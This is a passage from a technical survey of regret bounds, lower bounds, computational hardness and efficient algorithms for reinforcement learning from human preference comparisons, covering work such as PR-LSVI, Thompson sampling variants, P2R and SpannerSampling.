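The first term is the regret from learning preferences, and the other two are the regret from learning transitions. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 10 features, the first term is 10κ√T and the others are about 2,000√T each, ignoring constants and logarithms. The transition terms therefore dominate the bound when κ is 5, and the preference term dominates when κ is 22,000. The bound in the paper's abstract is smaller, with no κ and with |A| only in a minor term, but the proof in the appendix gives the formula above.

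### What a computer would have to do

Several lines of the algorithm are easy to compute. Fitting θ̂ is a concave problem. Finding θᴸ is not, because the sigmoid makes g nonlinear, but Wu and Sun avoid this by maximizing the likelihood directly over vectors of bounded length, which is also a concave problem. For additive features, computing φ(π) for one policy takes a single pass through the steps, and updating V̄ takes about d² operations.

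Steps 2 and 3 involve all policies. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the step number picks one of 4 actions for each of the 10 × 10 combinations of state and step, so there are 4^100 such policies, or about 10^60. One that can depend on the whole history picks an action for each of about 11 billion possible sequences of states, so the number of such policies has about 6.7 billion digits.

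The regret proof still works with this many policies because their number enters it at most through a logarithm, and the natural logarithm of 4^100 is only about 139. For history-dependent policies even the logarithm would be enormous, so Pacchiano and colleagues count only the policies that are optimal for some θ. Since θ has d entries, a set of manageable size approximates all of these policies. However, the running time of a program that lists the policies grows with their number, not with its logarithm.

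If the utility is known and additive, dynamic programming finds the best of the 10^60 policies with about 4,000 multiplications, so a large number of policies does not by itself make a search slow. Dynamic programming works backwards from the task's last step, computing for each state the best action and the utility still obtainable from there. This works because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the learner got there, a property that steps 2 and 3 lack.

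### Keeping the policies that survive

Wu and Sun explain the obstacles in an appendix. One is that these algorithms keep a set of policies and eliminate those that look suboptimal. This set can be exponentially large even if the states and actions fit in a small table.

The learner doesn't have to store the set as a list, however. For additive features and known transitions, it can test whether a given policy π survives by looking for the policy π′ that beats it most clearly, which means maximizing

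(φ(π′) − φ(π))·θᴸ − γ‖φ(π′) − φ(π)‖.

This expression is concave in φ(π′). *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) points out that the average visit frequencies of policies form a convex set, so if policies may randomize, the possible values of φ(π′) also form a convex set with a short description. The test is then a convex problem that standard methods solve in polynomial time.

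Searching among the surviving policies is harder because they need not form a convex set. Suppose two policies trail the current favorite by the same estimated amount, and one has more of a barely explored feature than the favorite while the other has less by the same amount. Either could be the best, so both survive. A policy that follows one or the other with equal probability has the same average amount of that feature as the favorite. The uncertainty cancels but the estimated shortfall remains, so the learner can rule the mixture out. Methods that move gradually from one candidate to a better one can therefore get stuck.

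Wu and Sun say only that it is unclear how to maintain such a set efficiently. That leaves open whether an efficient method exists.

### Finding the pair that differs most

Step 3 maximizes a norm, and a norm does not split into separate contributions from each step. Suppose the task has two steps, and let a and b be the expected feature differences between the two policies at the first and second step. With M = V̄⁻¹,

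‖a + b‖² = aᵀMa + bᵀMb + 2aᵀMb.

The cross term 2aᵀMb depends on both steps. For example, if there is a single feature, M is 1, and the learner can make a and b each +1 or −1, then each step contributes 1 to the sum of squares whatever the learner chooses. But the total, (a + b)², is 4 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ. Dynamic programming would have to choose b without knowing a, even though the better b depends on the sign of a.

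Adding the running total of the features to the state would give the last step access to what came before, but with 4 actions per step there may be a million different totals after 10 steps, even when transitions are deterministic. If they are random, this doesn't work at all, because the norm applies to an average over all possible trajectories and the running total covers only one.

Efroni and colleagues face the same problem when the learner receives a noisy numerical score for each trajectory. Their optimistic algorithm maximizes estimated utility plus a norm. They note that this is a convex maximization problem, which is NP-hard in general, and that the norm rules out dynamic programming. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem.

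A short reduction from the maximum-cut problem shows that this particular step is hard, which the hardness of a general class does not settle. The maximum-cut problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two sides to maximize the number of edges between them, and it is NP-hard. The reduction uses a task with one step per vertex and one feature per edge. At each step, the learner puts that step's vertex on the left or right. For each edge at that vertex, "left" adds 1 to the edge's feature if the vertex is the edge's first endpoint and subtracts 1 if it is the second, while "right" does the opposite. At the end, an edge's feature is 0 if its endpoints are on the same side and 2 or −2 if they are on different sides. The squared length of φ is therefore four times the number of edges between the two sides.

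The first round starts with no data, so every policy survives and V̄ is a multiple of the identity. The two policies that differ most are then a maximum cut and the same cut with left and right swapped. An algorithm that always carried out step 3 exactly in polynomial time could therefore also solve maximum cut in polynomial time.

The proof would also work with an approximate answer. If the learner runs a pair whose norm is at least 1/c of the largest, the regret bound grows by at most a factor of c. Without step 2, such a pair would be easy to find for additive features. The learner would change coordinates so that the norm becomes ordinary length, then use dynamic programming to find the policies with the highest and lowest values of each of the d coordinates. The best of these d pairs has at least 1/√d of the largest norm, and finding it requires solving 2d ordinary planning problems.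 But step 2 may have eliminated these policies, and running eliminated policies would add regret without limit. There is no known efficient way to find a pair with a large enough norm among the policies that survive step 2.

### Why bonuses for single steps do not help

When a learner observes a reward at every step, it can explore by adding a bonus to each action it has rarely tried. The bonuses add up across steps, so dynamic programming can handle them. Wu and Sun explain why this approach fails for comparisons of trajectories. If a two-step trajectory has a total reward of 1, the steps may have contributed 1 and 0, or 0.5 each, and the feedback does not distinguish these cases.

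The norm ‖a + b‖ can be tiny while ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are both large. If two actions always occur together, the learner soon learns their combined value but never their separate values. Adding up separate bonuses for the two actions would still give a valid upper bound on the uncertainty, but that bound might never shrink, and the learner would keep exploring a combined value it already knows well enough.

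Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret for a related problem, in which the learner receives a single good-or-bad label per trajectory. Wu and Sun point out that the algorithm relies on explorability, which roughly means that the learner can vary every feature direction by choosing suitable policies. This assumption can fail even in small tabular tasks.

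### General function classes

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) replaces linear utilities with a more general preference model that includes the sigmoid model as a special case. It assumes only that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another belongs to a known class of functions, that the transition probabilities belong to another known class, and that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

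The algorithm fits the preference function by least squares. Its confidence set contains every function in the class whose predictions on past pairs are close to those of the fit. The uncertainty about a new pair is the largest disagreement between any two functions in this set. Because the rewards are hidden, the algorithm cannot use the usual test of a transition model, which is how well it predicts future reward. It instead tests each model on the function of the next state about which the plausible models disagree most. As before, it keeps the policies that no other policy clearly beats and runs the two that maximize total uncertainty.

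The bound uses a measure of complexity called the eluder dimension. A pair of trajectories counts as new if two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier pairs but disagree on this one. The eluder dimension is, roughly, the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is new. With d_P and d_F for the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes, and N_P and N_F for the numbers of functions needed to approximate each class closely, the regret is

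Õ( √(d_P H T log N_P) + √(d_F T log N_F) ).

Chen and colleagues measure regret in preference probability and add the two shortfalls; averaging them would halve the bound. Converting the regret to utility would multiply the bound by a factor that grows at most about linearly with the range of utilities. For the sigmoid model with d features, d_F is of order dκ² and log N_F is of order d, so the second term is again of order κd√T. For linear preference functions and transitions, the bound matches a lower bound they prove, up to a factor of √H and logarithmic factors.

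The person can also compare n trajectories per round, in all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For the same total number of trajectories, the preference term shrinks by a factor of √n, but the learner has to search for n policies at once instead of two.

Chen and colleagues call their algorithm computationally inefficient and attribute this to feedback that depends on whole trajectories. The algorithm has the same difficulties with surviving policies and pair selection as the linear algorithm. For a general class, it must also search the confidence set for the two functions that disagree most while both still fit the data, whereas a linear class has a simple formula for this largest disagreement. The difficulty of the search depends on the class, and for some classes, including small neural networks, even the initial least-squares fit is NP-hard in the worst case.

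### Hard steps and hard tasks

A hard step in one algorithm doesn't make the learning task hard, because another algorithm may avoid that step. For additive rewards in linear models, Wu and Sun avoid it by adding random noise to the estimated rewards, so that ordinary dynamic programming is enough. The maximum-cut reduction therefore applies to choosing a pair exactly, not to every way of learning from comparisons.

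When features depend on the whole trajectory, Wu and Sun say it is unclear how to plan efficiently, even with a small table of states. A second reduction shows that no efficient method can exist for all such features unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomized algorithms. In this reduction, the learner sets one of the H variables in a logical formula to true or false at each step. The only feature is 1 if the finished assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and θ is 1. With d = 1 and κ about 5, Theorem 1 gives regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. If the formula can be satisfied, any learner with such regret must soon produce a satisfying assignment. A computer can simulate the person's answers because θ is known, so an efficient learner would solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

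## Lower bounds on regret and on computation

An upper bound on regret shows what one algorithm achieves, but a better algorithm may exist. A lower bound limits how well any algorithm can do, so if the two bounds grow at the same rate, further work can improve only constants and logarithmic factors.

These worst-case lower bounds show that every algorithm does badly on some problem. Which problem that is depends on the algorithm, since a learner that always shows response A has no regret when A is the best response.

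### Two worlds with nearly the same answers

Suppose there are two options, A and B. In one world, A has the higher utility by Δ, and in the other, B does. Showing A twice gives zero regret in the first world and Δ in the second, while showing A against B gives Δ/2 in both. Whatever pair the learner shows, its regret in the two worlds adds up to Δ per round. To keep regret low in both, it must behave differently in each, and it can distinguish them only from people's answers.

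With Δ = 0.01, A wins 50.25 percent of its comparisons with B in the first world and 49.75 percent in the second. Over 10,000 comparisons, the expected number of wins is 5,025 or 4,975, with a standard deviation of 50, so the learner will often guess wrong about which world it is in.

The general proof measures how far the answers differ between the worlds by their KL divergence. Under the sigmoid model, this is at most Δ²/2 per comparison. A standard inequality (Bretagnolle–Huber) then shows that the expected regrets in the two worlds add up to at least

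(ΔT/4) · e^(−TΔ²/2).

A large Δ is easy to detect, and a small Δ causes little regret. The worst value for the learner is Δ = 1/√T, which forces a regret of at least 0.076√T in one of the two worlds, or about 7.6 over 10,000 rounds. This bound does not contain κ because the two options have almost equal utilities, so the argument can't show whether the κ terms in the upper bounds are necessary.

### Regret against queries

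Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, let the learner decide in each round whether to ask for a comparison. For K options, they prove two limits:

- Every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem.
- If an algorithm guarantees regret of order √K · T^(1−β) on every problem, then on some problem it must make at least order T^(2β) queries.

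For a million rounds, ignoring constants and K, the trade-off looks like this:

| β | Regret, T^(1−β) | Regret per round | Queries, T^(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

A learner that makes n queries over T rounds has regret T/√n, because n comparisons can determine a utility gap only to within about 1/√n, and the learner may then lose that much in every round. Achieving the best possible rate therefore requires querying in a constant fraction of rounds. Making a thousand times fewer queries increases the regret by a factor of about 32.

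The proof starts from a problem in which one option leads all the others by Δ. A second problem raises one of the trailing options by 2Δ, making it the best. A learner with low regret must rarely choose this option in the first problem and usually choose it in the second. Only queries that involve the option can distinguish the two problems, and the learner needs about 1/Δ² of them. Any of the K − 1 trailing options could be the raised one, so the total is of order K/Δ². Sekhari and colleagues set Δ in proportion to √K · T^(−β), which makes the total of order T^(2β). The constants are small, and the lower bound from the proof is thousands of times below T^(2β).

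Their proof uses a linear link, in which the chance of a win is (1 + utility difference)/2. Their regret adds the two shortfalls, which changes only a constant. The sigmoid doesn't change the rates either, because when one utility is raised by 2Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of an answer is again at most Δ²/2. Wu and Sun's randomized algorithm matches the trade-off in its dependence on T.

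The hard problems have gaps that shrink as T grows. If the best option leads by a fixed gap Δ in every context, far fewer queries can be enough. Sekhari and colleagues give an algorithm, AURORA, that makes a query only when the preference functions consistent with the data so far imply different best options. For a fixed gap, its number of queries grows only logarithmically with T. They also prove that any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T needs at least order K/Δ² queries once T is large. For ten options and a gap of 0.1, K/Δ² is 1,000.

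### What a utility is worth when preferences change

The bounds so far assume that preferences stay the same. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) drop both this assumption and utilities. Before the first round, an adversary chooses, for every round, the probability that each of the K options beats each other option. These probabilities can be arbitrary and may form circular preferences, so there may be no option that beats all others. Saha et al. therefore rank options by Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly chosen other option, and measure regret against the option with the highest total score.

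One algorithm achieves regret of at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and provably, no algorithm can do better than order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) if there are at least four options.

The lower bound comes from a hard problem in which half the options are good and half are bad. Two options from the same half are evenly matched, and a good option beats a bad one 90 percent of the time, except that one good option beats the bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε. This option has the highest Borda score, but it still ties with every other good option. The learner can find it only by comparing good options with bad ones, and each such comparison adds about 0.2 to the regret, because their Borda scores are about 0.7 and 0.3. The learner needs about K/ε² of these comparisons. If it stops searching instead, it incurs regret of about ε in every round. The adversary sets ε to about (K/T)^(1/3), which makes the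 total regret of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) in either case.

The higher regret in this example comes from the lack of a utility, not from changing preferences, since the table is the same in every round. Under the sigmoid model, two options that tie have equal utilities, so they beat any third option equally often. A learner can therefore find the best option by comparing good options with each other, which adds little regret.

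Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot (2015), in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits*, keep the adversary but give every option a utility between 0 and 1 in each round. Their algorithm, REX3, keeps one weight per option and works as follows:

1. Draw two options independently, with probabilities that follow the weights plus a little uniform exploration.
2. Observe the difference between their utilities.
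3. Increase the winner's weight and decrease the loser's, each in proportion to the difference divided by the probability of drawing that option.

The learner never sees a utility on its own, so its updates estimate how far each option's utility exceeds the average utility of the learner's own choices, which is enough to find the best option. The regret is of order √(KT log K), close to the lower bound of √(KT) that Gajane and colleagues also prove. For ten options and a million rounds, ignoring constants, √(KT log K) is about 4,800, while K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is about 21,500. The comparison is fair for a linear link, because Borda regret is then between half and all of the utility regret.

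However, REX3 receives more information than a sigmoid comparison provides, because its proof assumes that the learner sees the exact utility difference. If utilities are 0 or 1, this difference is a noiseless win, loss or draw, and *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) notes that draws must then occur whenever there are more than two options. A single random bit would also work under a linear link, because its average is a linear function of the utility difference. Under the sigmoid, the average is a nonlinear function of that difference, which matters once utilities change.

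### When an answer reveals only which option is better

In *Dueling Convex Optimization*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021) study a learner that chooses two points and receives one noisy bit indicating which has the lower value of a convex function. If the function stays fixed, the learner can use these bits to move downhill and find a point within ε of the minimum. The number of comparisons it needs grows as 1/ε for smooth functions and as log(1/ε) for smooth and strongly convex ones. They prove that this goal is impossible if the function may change from round to round.

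An example on the interval from −1 to 1 shows the problem. In the first world, the loss is 10x in a random third of the rounds and −x in the others. The average loss is 8x/3, so the best fixed point is −1. In the second world, the loss is x instead of 10x in the same rounds, so the average is −x/3 and the best fixed point is 1. In every round, the same point in any pair has the lower loss in both worlds, so the learner gets identical answers and must behave identically.

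If the points the learner shows have average position m, its expected regret per round is (8/3)(1 + m) in the first world and (1/3)(1 − m) in the second. The larger of the two is smallest at m = −7/9, where both are about 0.59, so worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. Flipping each answer with a fixed probability would not help, because the noise would be the same in both worlds.

Sigmoid answers also depend on the size of the utility gap. Suppose the learner compares two points that are 0.02 apart. Over many rounds, the left point wins 51.3 percent of the time in the first world and 49.8 percent in the second, so the win rate indicates the right direction in both. This works because σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4 for small z, which lets the learner estimate the average gap from the average win rate.

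The points must be close together because the sigmoid flattens for large gaps, where it behaves much like a sign function. If the learner compares −1 with 1 in the first world, −1 wins only 41 percent of the time, although it is the best point.

When there are only two options, the learner can't avoid large utility gaps. Suppose option A is better than option B by 10 in a random third of the rounds and worse by about 1.1 in the others. A leads by 2.6 on average but wins only half of its comparisons. If A and B are swapped, the answers are still fair coin tosses, so no learner can tell the two cases apart, and every learner has a regret of at least 1.3 per round in one of them. With gaps of at most 1, the same construction forces a regret of about 0.01 per round. REX3's √T rate for utility regret therefore can't extend to sigmoid answers when utilities change arbitrarily. Gradient methods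 avoid this problem by comparing nearby points.

### A learner that can only sample from a language model

The limits described so far come from a lack of information, so unlimited computing power would not remove them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how much computation a learner needs when the options are all possible responses of a language model. It counts how often the learner asks for feedback separately from how often it samples from a model.

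The learner starts from a base model π_ref and considers policies of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(η φ(x, y)·θ),

where η is the inverse strength of the KL penalty. (Foster and colleagues write β for 1/η.) If the utility is φ(x, y)·θ, then π_θ is the best policy once the penalty is included. The learner doesn't know the features or the base model's probabilities in advance. Under the weaker form of access, it submits a prompt and receives one response from the base model, together with the features of that response. Under the stronger form, it can also choose θ and sample from π_θ.

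The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the best policy makes any response more likely than the base model does. It is roughly the number of samples needed to get a good response by chance, and it is at most e^(ηR), where R is the largest utility difference.

For R = 1, Foster and colleagues prove that some problem forces the learner either to ask for feedback on at least an eighth as many responses as exist, or to draw at least order

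min( C, e^(η/2), e^(d/(2η²)) )

samples. The problem has a single prompt and one hidden response with utility 1, while all others have utility 0. With η = 20 and d = 8,000, the base model might produce the hidden response once in 22,000 samples, while the best policy produces it more than 99.99 percent of the time. The learner can keep sampling from the base model until the response appears. It can also guess θ and sample from π_θ, but this helps only if the guess points at least slightly towards the true θ. In 8,000 dimensions, a random guess does so about once in 22,000 tries or less.

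One rating identifies the hidden response once the learner has it, so the difficulty here is not a lack of feedback. Other algorithms need only about d²/ε² ratings to come within ε of the best policy, regardless of coverage, but some of their steps have no known efficient implementation.

The lower bound also holds for comparisons. Until the learner finds the hidden response, it can only compare responses of equal utility, and each is equally likely to be preferred. A learner with low regret must also find the hidden response, so the same lower bound applies to it. Unlike the hardness results for multi-step tasks, this proof doesn't rely on an unproven assumption about NP-hard problems, but it does assume that the learner can access responses only by sampling. The bound would not apply to a learner with a fast routine for finding the response that maximizes φ(x, y)·θ.

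### Why it can be hard to explore with trained policies

Even good coverage doesn't help every kind of algorithm. Foster and colleagues call exploration "proper" if the learner asks for feedback only on responses drawn from some π_θ. This includes any method that trains a policy of this form on a loss function, whatever the loss, and explores by sampling from it. They prove that no proper algorithm can keep the number of ratings polynomial in d, η, 1/ε and 1/δ while keeping its running time polynomial in d, e^η, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Since C is at most e^η when R = 1, the result holds even if the running time is allowed to grow polynomially with C as coverage gets worse.

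The proof relies on the randomized exponential time hypothesis, the unproven but widely used assumption that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to decide whether certain logical formulas (3-SAT) can be satisfied. The reduction starts from the related problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses of a formula as possible. Each clause becomes a response, and each assignment of values becomes a θ. Unless θ satisfies a large share of the clauses, π_θ almost always produces an uninformative "null" response. Comparing two null responses doesn't help, because they have equal utility. The learner must therefore solve the hard problem before it can collect useful feedback.

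The result rules out a way of exploring, and the task itself remains solvable. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that solves the same problems in time polynomial in d and e^η. It needs only samples from the base model and has two phases:

1. Sample many pairs of responses from the base model, but ask for feedback only when the features of a pair differ in a direction that is still uncertain. The number of such pairs is limited for the same reason as in the elliptical potential lemma, so extra sampling costs computation but no extra feedback.
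2. Repeatedly fit θ and collect feedback on new pairs. One response comes from the base model. The other comes from a version of π_θ that ignores estimated utility differences in directions that are still uncertain. The learner produces it by drawing about C responses from the base model and keeping one with a suitable probability.

The restriction in the second phase prevents a poor estimate of θ from favoring responses that the base model almost never produces. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

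R²η d² / min(ε, 1/η) ratings and C R²η² · (number of ratings)² samples.

The number of ratings doesn't depend on C. With R = 1, η = 20, d = 10 and ε = 0.05, it is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm is efficient in theory, but for C = 22,000 it needs about 10^16 samples, far too many to be practical. The final policy also needs about C samples from the base model for each response.

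To learn from comparisons, Foster and colleagues replace the least-squares fit with logistic regression. This multiplies the amount of feedback needed by e^R, which is close to κ when R is large. Their guarantee covers the final policy, not the regret during learning. Half of the responses in the second phase come from the base model. If that model is clearly worse than the best policy, regret grows linearly with the number of rounds until the learner stops exploring.

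For numerical rewards, Foster and colleagues also reduce the dependence on coverage with a second algorithm, which explores token by token and can restart from any partial response. The computation it needs depends on the largest factor by which the best policy makes any next token more likely. For a response of 100 tokens, this factor may be only 2 when C is 2^100. The algorithm requires that a formula linear in known features also describes the best policy at every token. Linear utility for whole responses doesn't guarantee this.

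## Algorithms with polynomial running time: randomization and regression

In multi-step tasks, earlier algorithms search for the best pair of policies to compare, which takes a lot of computation. Wu and Sun replace this search with random noise. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI (preference-based and randomized least-squares value iteration), was the first to learn from trajectory comparisons with both sublinear worst-case regret and polynomial running time, even among algorithms for tasks that fit in a small table. For single-step choices, other researchers use a standard regression method for most of the computation.

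### How PR-LSVI works

PR-LSVI assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features φ(s, a) of the state s and action a. The reward is φ(s, a)·θ, and the probability of moving to state s′ is φ(s, a)·μ(s′), where θ and μ are unknown. Any problem with few enough states and actions to list in a table fits this model if each state-action pair gets its own feature. A trajectory's features are the sum of the features at each step, scaled to have length at most 1, and θ has length at most B.

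Each round has five steps:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far.
2. Draw a noisy reward vector θ̂ + ξ. The noise ξ is Gaussian with covariance σ_r²V⁻¹, where V again records the feature differences between the trajectories that people have compared.
3. Plan backwards from the last step. At each step, predict the value of the next state by least squares from the current features, add more Gaussian noise, and add the noisy reward. The new policy picks the action with the highest total in every state.
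4. Run the new policy and the previous round's policy once each.
5. Draw pairs of reward vectors from the distribution in step 2. If they disagree by more than ε on average about the utility difference between the two trajectories, ask a person to compare them.

Comparing the new policy with the previous one is convenient for the proof. The previous policy was the new policy one round earlier, so their total regrets differ only by the first and last terms. It also doesn't depend on the current round's noise, as the proof requires. Wu and Sun add the practical reason that two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy becomes less random, and comparing them then reveals little.

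### Why noise works with dynamic programming

The norm ‖a + b‖ that earlier algorithms maximize has a cross term between the feature differences a and b at two steps. A noisy reward has none:

(a + b)·(θ̂ + ξ) = a·(θ̂ + ξ) + b·(θ̂ + ξ).

The learner draws ξ once and keeps it for the whole episode, so θ̂ + ξ is an ordinary reward vector and the planner can use dynamic programming. Suppose there is one feature, θ̂ is 0, and the learner can choose +1 or −1 for each of the feature's two values, a at the first step and b at the second. If ξ is positive, the planner picks +1 at both steps, and if ξ is negative, it picks −1 at both. Either way, |a + b| is 2, its largest possible value, and the planner did not have to coordinate the steps.

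The noise still reflects uncertainty about whole trajectories. For a feature difference z, the noise z·ξ has standard deviation σ_r w(z), where w(z) is the uncertainty used in the single-step proofs. If two actions have always occurred together, their noise terms are large individually but nearly cancel when added, which separate bonuses can't do because they are never negative.

A confidence bonus makes the learner optimistic in every round, whereas noise does so only in some rounds. If the standard deviation of the noise is at least as large as the estimation error, the noise offsets the error with a probability of at least about 16 percent, the chance that a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation. The proof only needs this probability to stay above some fixed positive constant.

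Noise can also make value estimates far too high where the learner has little data. PR-LSVI therefore sets a cutoff on the uncertainty about each state and action. Above the cutoff, the algorithm replaces the estimated future value with H − h, the highest utility still obtainable after step h. Just below the cutoff, it blends the two.

### The price in regret and queries

Theorem 4.2 states that, with high probability,

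Regret(T) = Õ( ε√d·T + d³H^2.5 γ√T + d^8.5 H^5.5 γ³ ),

Queries(T) = Õ( d⁴γ⁴/ε² ),

where γ = √(κ + B²).

The √T term grows only as √κ in the flatness constant κ, while the standard single-step proof gives κ. Under the sigmoid model, a utility error of x changes the expected log-likelihood by at least about x²/κ, so the data limit x² to order κ, and therefore x to order √κ.

The other factors are very large. With d = H = 10, d^8.5 H^5.5 in the last term is 10^14. Since κ is about 22,000 for ten steps, γ³ contributes another factor of about 3 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the trivial bound of 10 per round only after about 10^19 rounds.

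Much of this comes from the cutoff, which the theorem sets to 1/(d^2.5 H^1.5 γ). In the tabular case, the uncertainty about a state-action pair is roughly 1/√N after N visits. With d = H = 10, the algorithm starts to use its value estimate for a pair only after about 2 trillion visits to that pair.

The √T term in PR-LSVI's bound is also larger than in the bounds for algorithms that nobody can run efficiently. For a tabular model with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, d = 40, and the factor multiplying √T is about 3 billion, compared with about 900,000 in Pacchiano and colleagues' bound. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that PR-LSVI would have thousands of times more regret.

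The threshold ε controls how many comparisons the learner requests. With ε = T^(−β) and β at most 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of comparisons grows as T^(2β). This tradeoff matches the lower bound in its dependence on T.

The query bound can probably be made much smaller. For Gaussian draws, the average disagreement in step 5 is exactly (2/√π)σ_r w(z), or about 1.13σ_r w(z). The elliptical potential lemma limits how often w(z) can exceed a given value. Since σ_r is of order γ√d, the learner makes at most order d²γ²/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and κ = 22,000, this is about 2 million times smaller than the theorem's bound. With this formula, a program can also test the query condition without sampling reward vectors.

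### Thompson sampling for nonlinear models

For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun use Thompson sampling, which draws a complete model at random according to how plausible it is given the data. Their algorithm, PbTS, keeps a posterior distribution over transition models and another over reward functions. In each round it draws one of each, computes the best policy for that pair, and runs both this policy and the previous round's. It requests a comparison only if reward functions drawn from the posterior differ enough in how they evaluate the two resulting trajectories.

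The guarantee covers Bayesian regret, which is an average over tasks drawn from a known prior distribution. It can therefore hold even if regret is high on a few unlikely tasks. The bound is

Õ( εT + H²d_P √(T log N_P) + κd_R √(T log N_R) ),

where d_P and d_R are eluder dimensions of the transition and reward-difference classes, and N_P and N_R measure the sizes of these classes. For linear utility with d features, d_R and log N_R are both about d, so the last term is about κd^1.5 √T. The number of queries is at most of order κ²d_R log N_R/ε², with a slightly larger version of the eluder dimension.

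Computing the posterior is the bottleneck. Each answer multiplies the weight of every reward function by the probability of that answer under that function. For a general class of reward functions, the resulting posterior has no closed form and can be hard to sample from. Earlier work on ordinary rewards approximates sampling by bootstrapping, fitting several models to resampled data and picking one at random. This has worked well on standard benchmarks, but the regret proof assumes exact posterior samples.

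PbTS also accepts utilities that depend on a whole trajectory, and the proof does not change, but planning for them remains the obstacle.

### Later randomized algorithms

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, extend the approach to rewards and transitions described by a kernel. Their algorithm, PROSTO, replaces the Gaussian noise vector with a random function. The regret is

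Õ( κ · max( H^2.5 T^(1−a), H³ T^(1−b) ) ), with a = (s−1)²/(2s(s+1)) and b = (s−1)/(2(s+1)),

where s > 1 measures how smooth the kernel is relative to the number of coordinates. For three coordinates and a Matérn kernel (a common family) of smoothness 2.5, regret grows as T^0.86. Halving the average regret then takes about 130 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times for √T. The running time is polynomial in T but of order T^18 in this example, because the analysis evaluates the random function on a very fine grid. For 100 rounds, that is 10^36 operations. Pavlovic and colleagues also ran simulations with three coordinates, in which average regret fell over time. These took a few hours on an ordinary processor, so they must have used a much coarser approximation.

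Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, sample a value function without a separate reward model. Each round's greedy policy is again compared with the previous one. Their regret bound is of order H√(dTβ), where d measures the complexity of the value functions and β is of order κ² times the logarithm of the size of the class. The value they give for the sigmoid, κ = 2, is the value for a linear link. Under the sigmoid, the bound includes an unstated factor of about 22,000 in a ten-step task. The bound can also be vacuous for a finite class, because the proof enlarges the class to include every possible posterior, and the logarithm of its size may then grow in proportion to T. The algorithm as analyzed can run efficiently only if fast routines for posterior sampling and planning are available. Approximate sampling is available, but the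 guarantee does not cover it.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines random exploration with an oracle that finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward. This avoids a specific assumption about transitions, and the algorithm is tractable whenever the oracle is. The paper bounds both regret and the quality of the last policy. *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) samples from posteriors over rewards and transitions, and its efficient approximation outperformed existing methods in simulations and image generation. Its guarantee is for simple regret, the shortfall of the final policy, so it does not bound losses during learning.

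### Turning comparisons into rewards

Decades of research have produced fast algorithms for learning from numerical rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show how to reuse them. Their interface, P2R, sits between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It first runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory τ₀. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, P2R does the following:

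1. Check every utility function that is still compatible with the data. If they nearly agree on how far τ is ahead of τ₀, return that lead as the reward.
2. Otherwise, ask for many comparisons of τ with τ₀. Find the utility difference that would produce the observed win rate under the sigmoid model, return it, and discard the utility functions that no longer fit.

The rewards are slightly wrong, so the underlying algorithm must tolerate an error of g in each. For a small table, g can be about ε/H, where ε is the target shortfall of the final policy. P2R then finds such a policy with as many trajectories as the underlying algorithm would need with true rewards. P2R also requires Õ(κ²d²/g²) comparisons, where d is the eluder dimension of the utility class. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and H = 10, that is about 25 million comparisons for κ = 5 and about 5 × 10^14 for κ = 22,000. P2R compares everything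 with the same random trajectory, so many comparisons are lopsided and provide little information.

The theorem bounds sample counts because it requires only a sample-count guarantee from the underlying algorithm. Such an algorithm may try terrible policies as long as it returns a good one. Comparing with τ₀ also adds regret, since a random trajectory is usually poor. Running the algorithm and then always using the policy it returns typically gives regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T.

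P2R's running time depends on the underlying algorithm. If people can compare single actions in single states, standard methods apply directly. If they compare whole trajectories, the underlying algorithm must learn from one number per trajectory, which brings back some of the planning problems that PR-LSVI avoids.

### Online regression and best-response regret

*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) reduces learning from comparisons to predicting their outcomes, for single-step choices among K options. Each context has a table of scores f(a, b), where a score is twice the probability that option a beats option b, minus one. A certain win scores 1, an even chance 0 and a certain loss −1. The scores don't have to come from utilities, but the paper assumes realizability, which means that the true tables belong to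 a known class of functions F.

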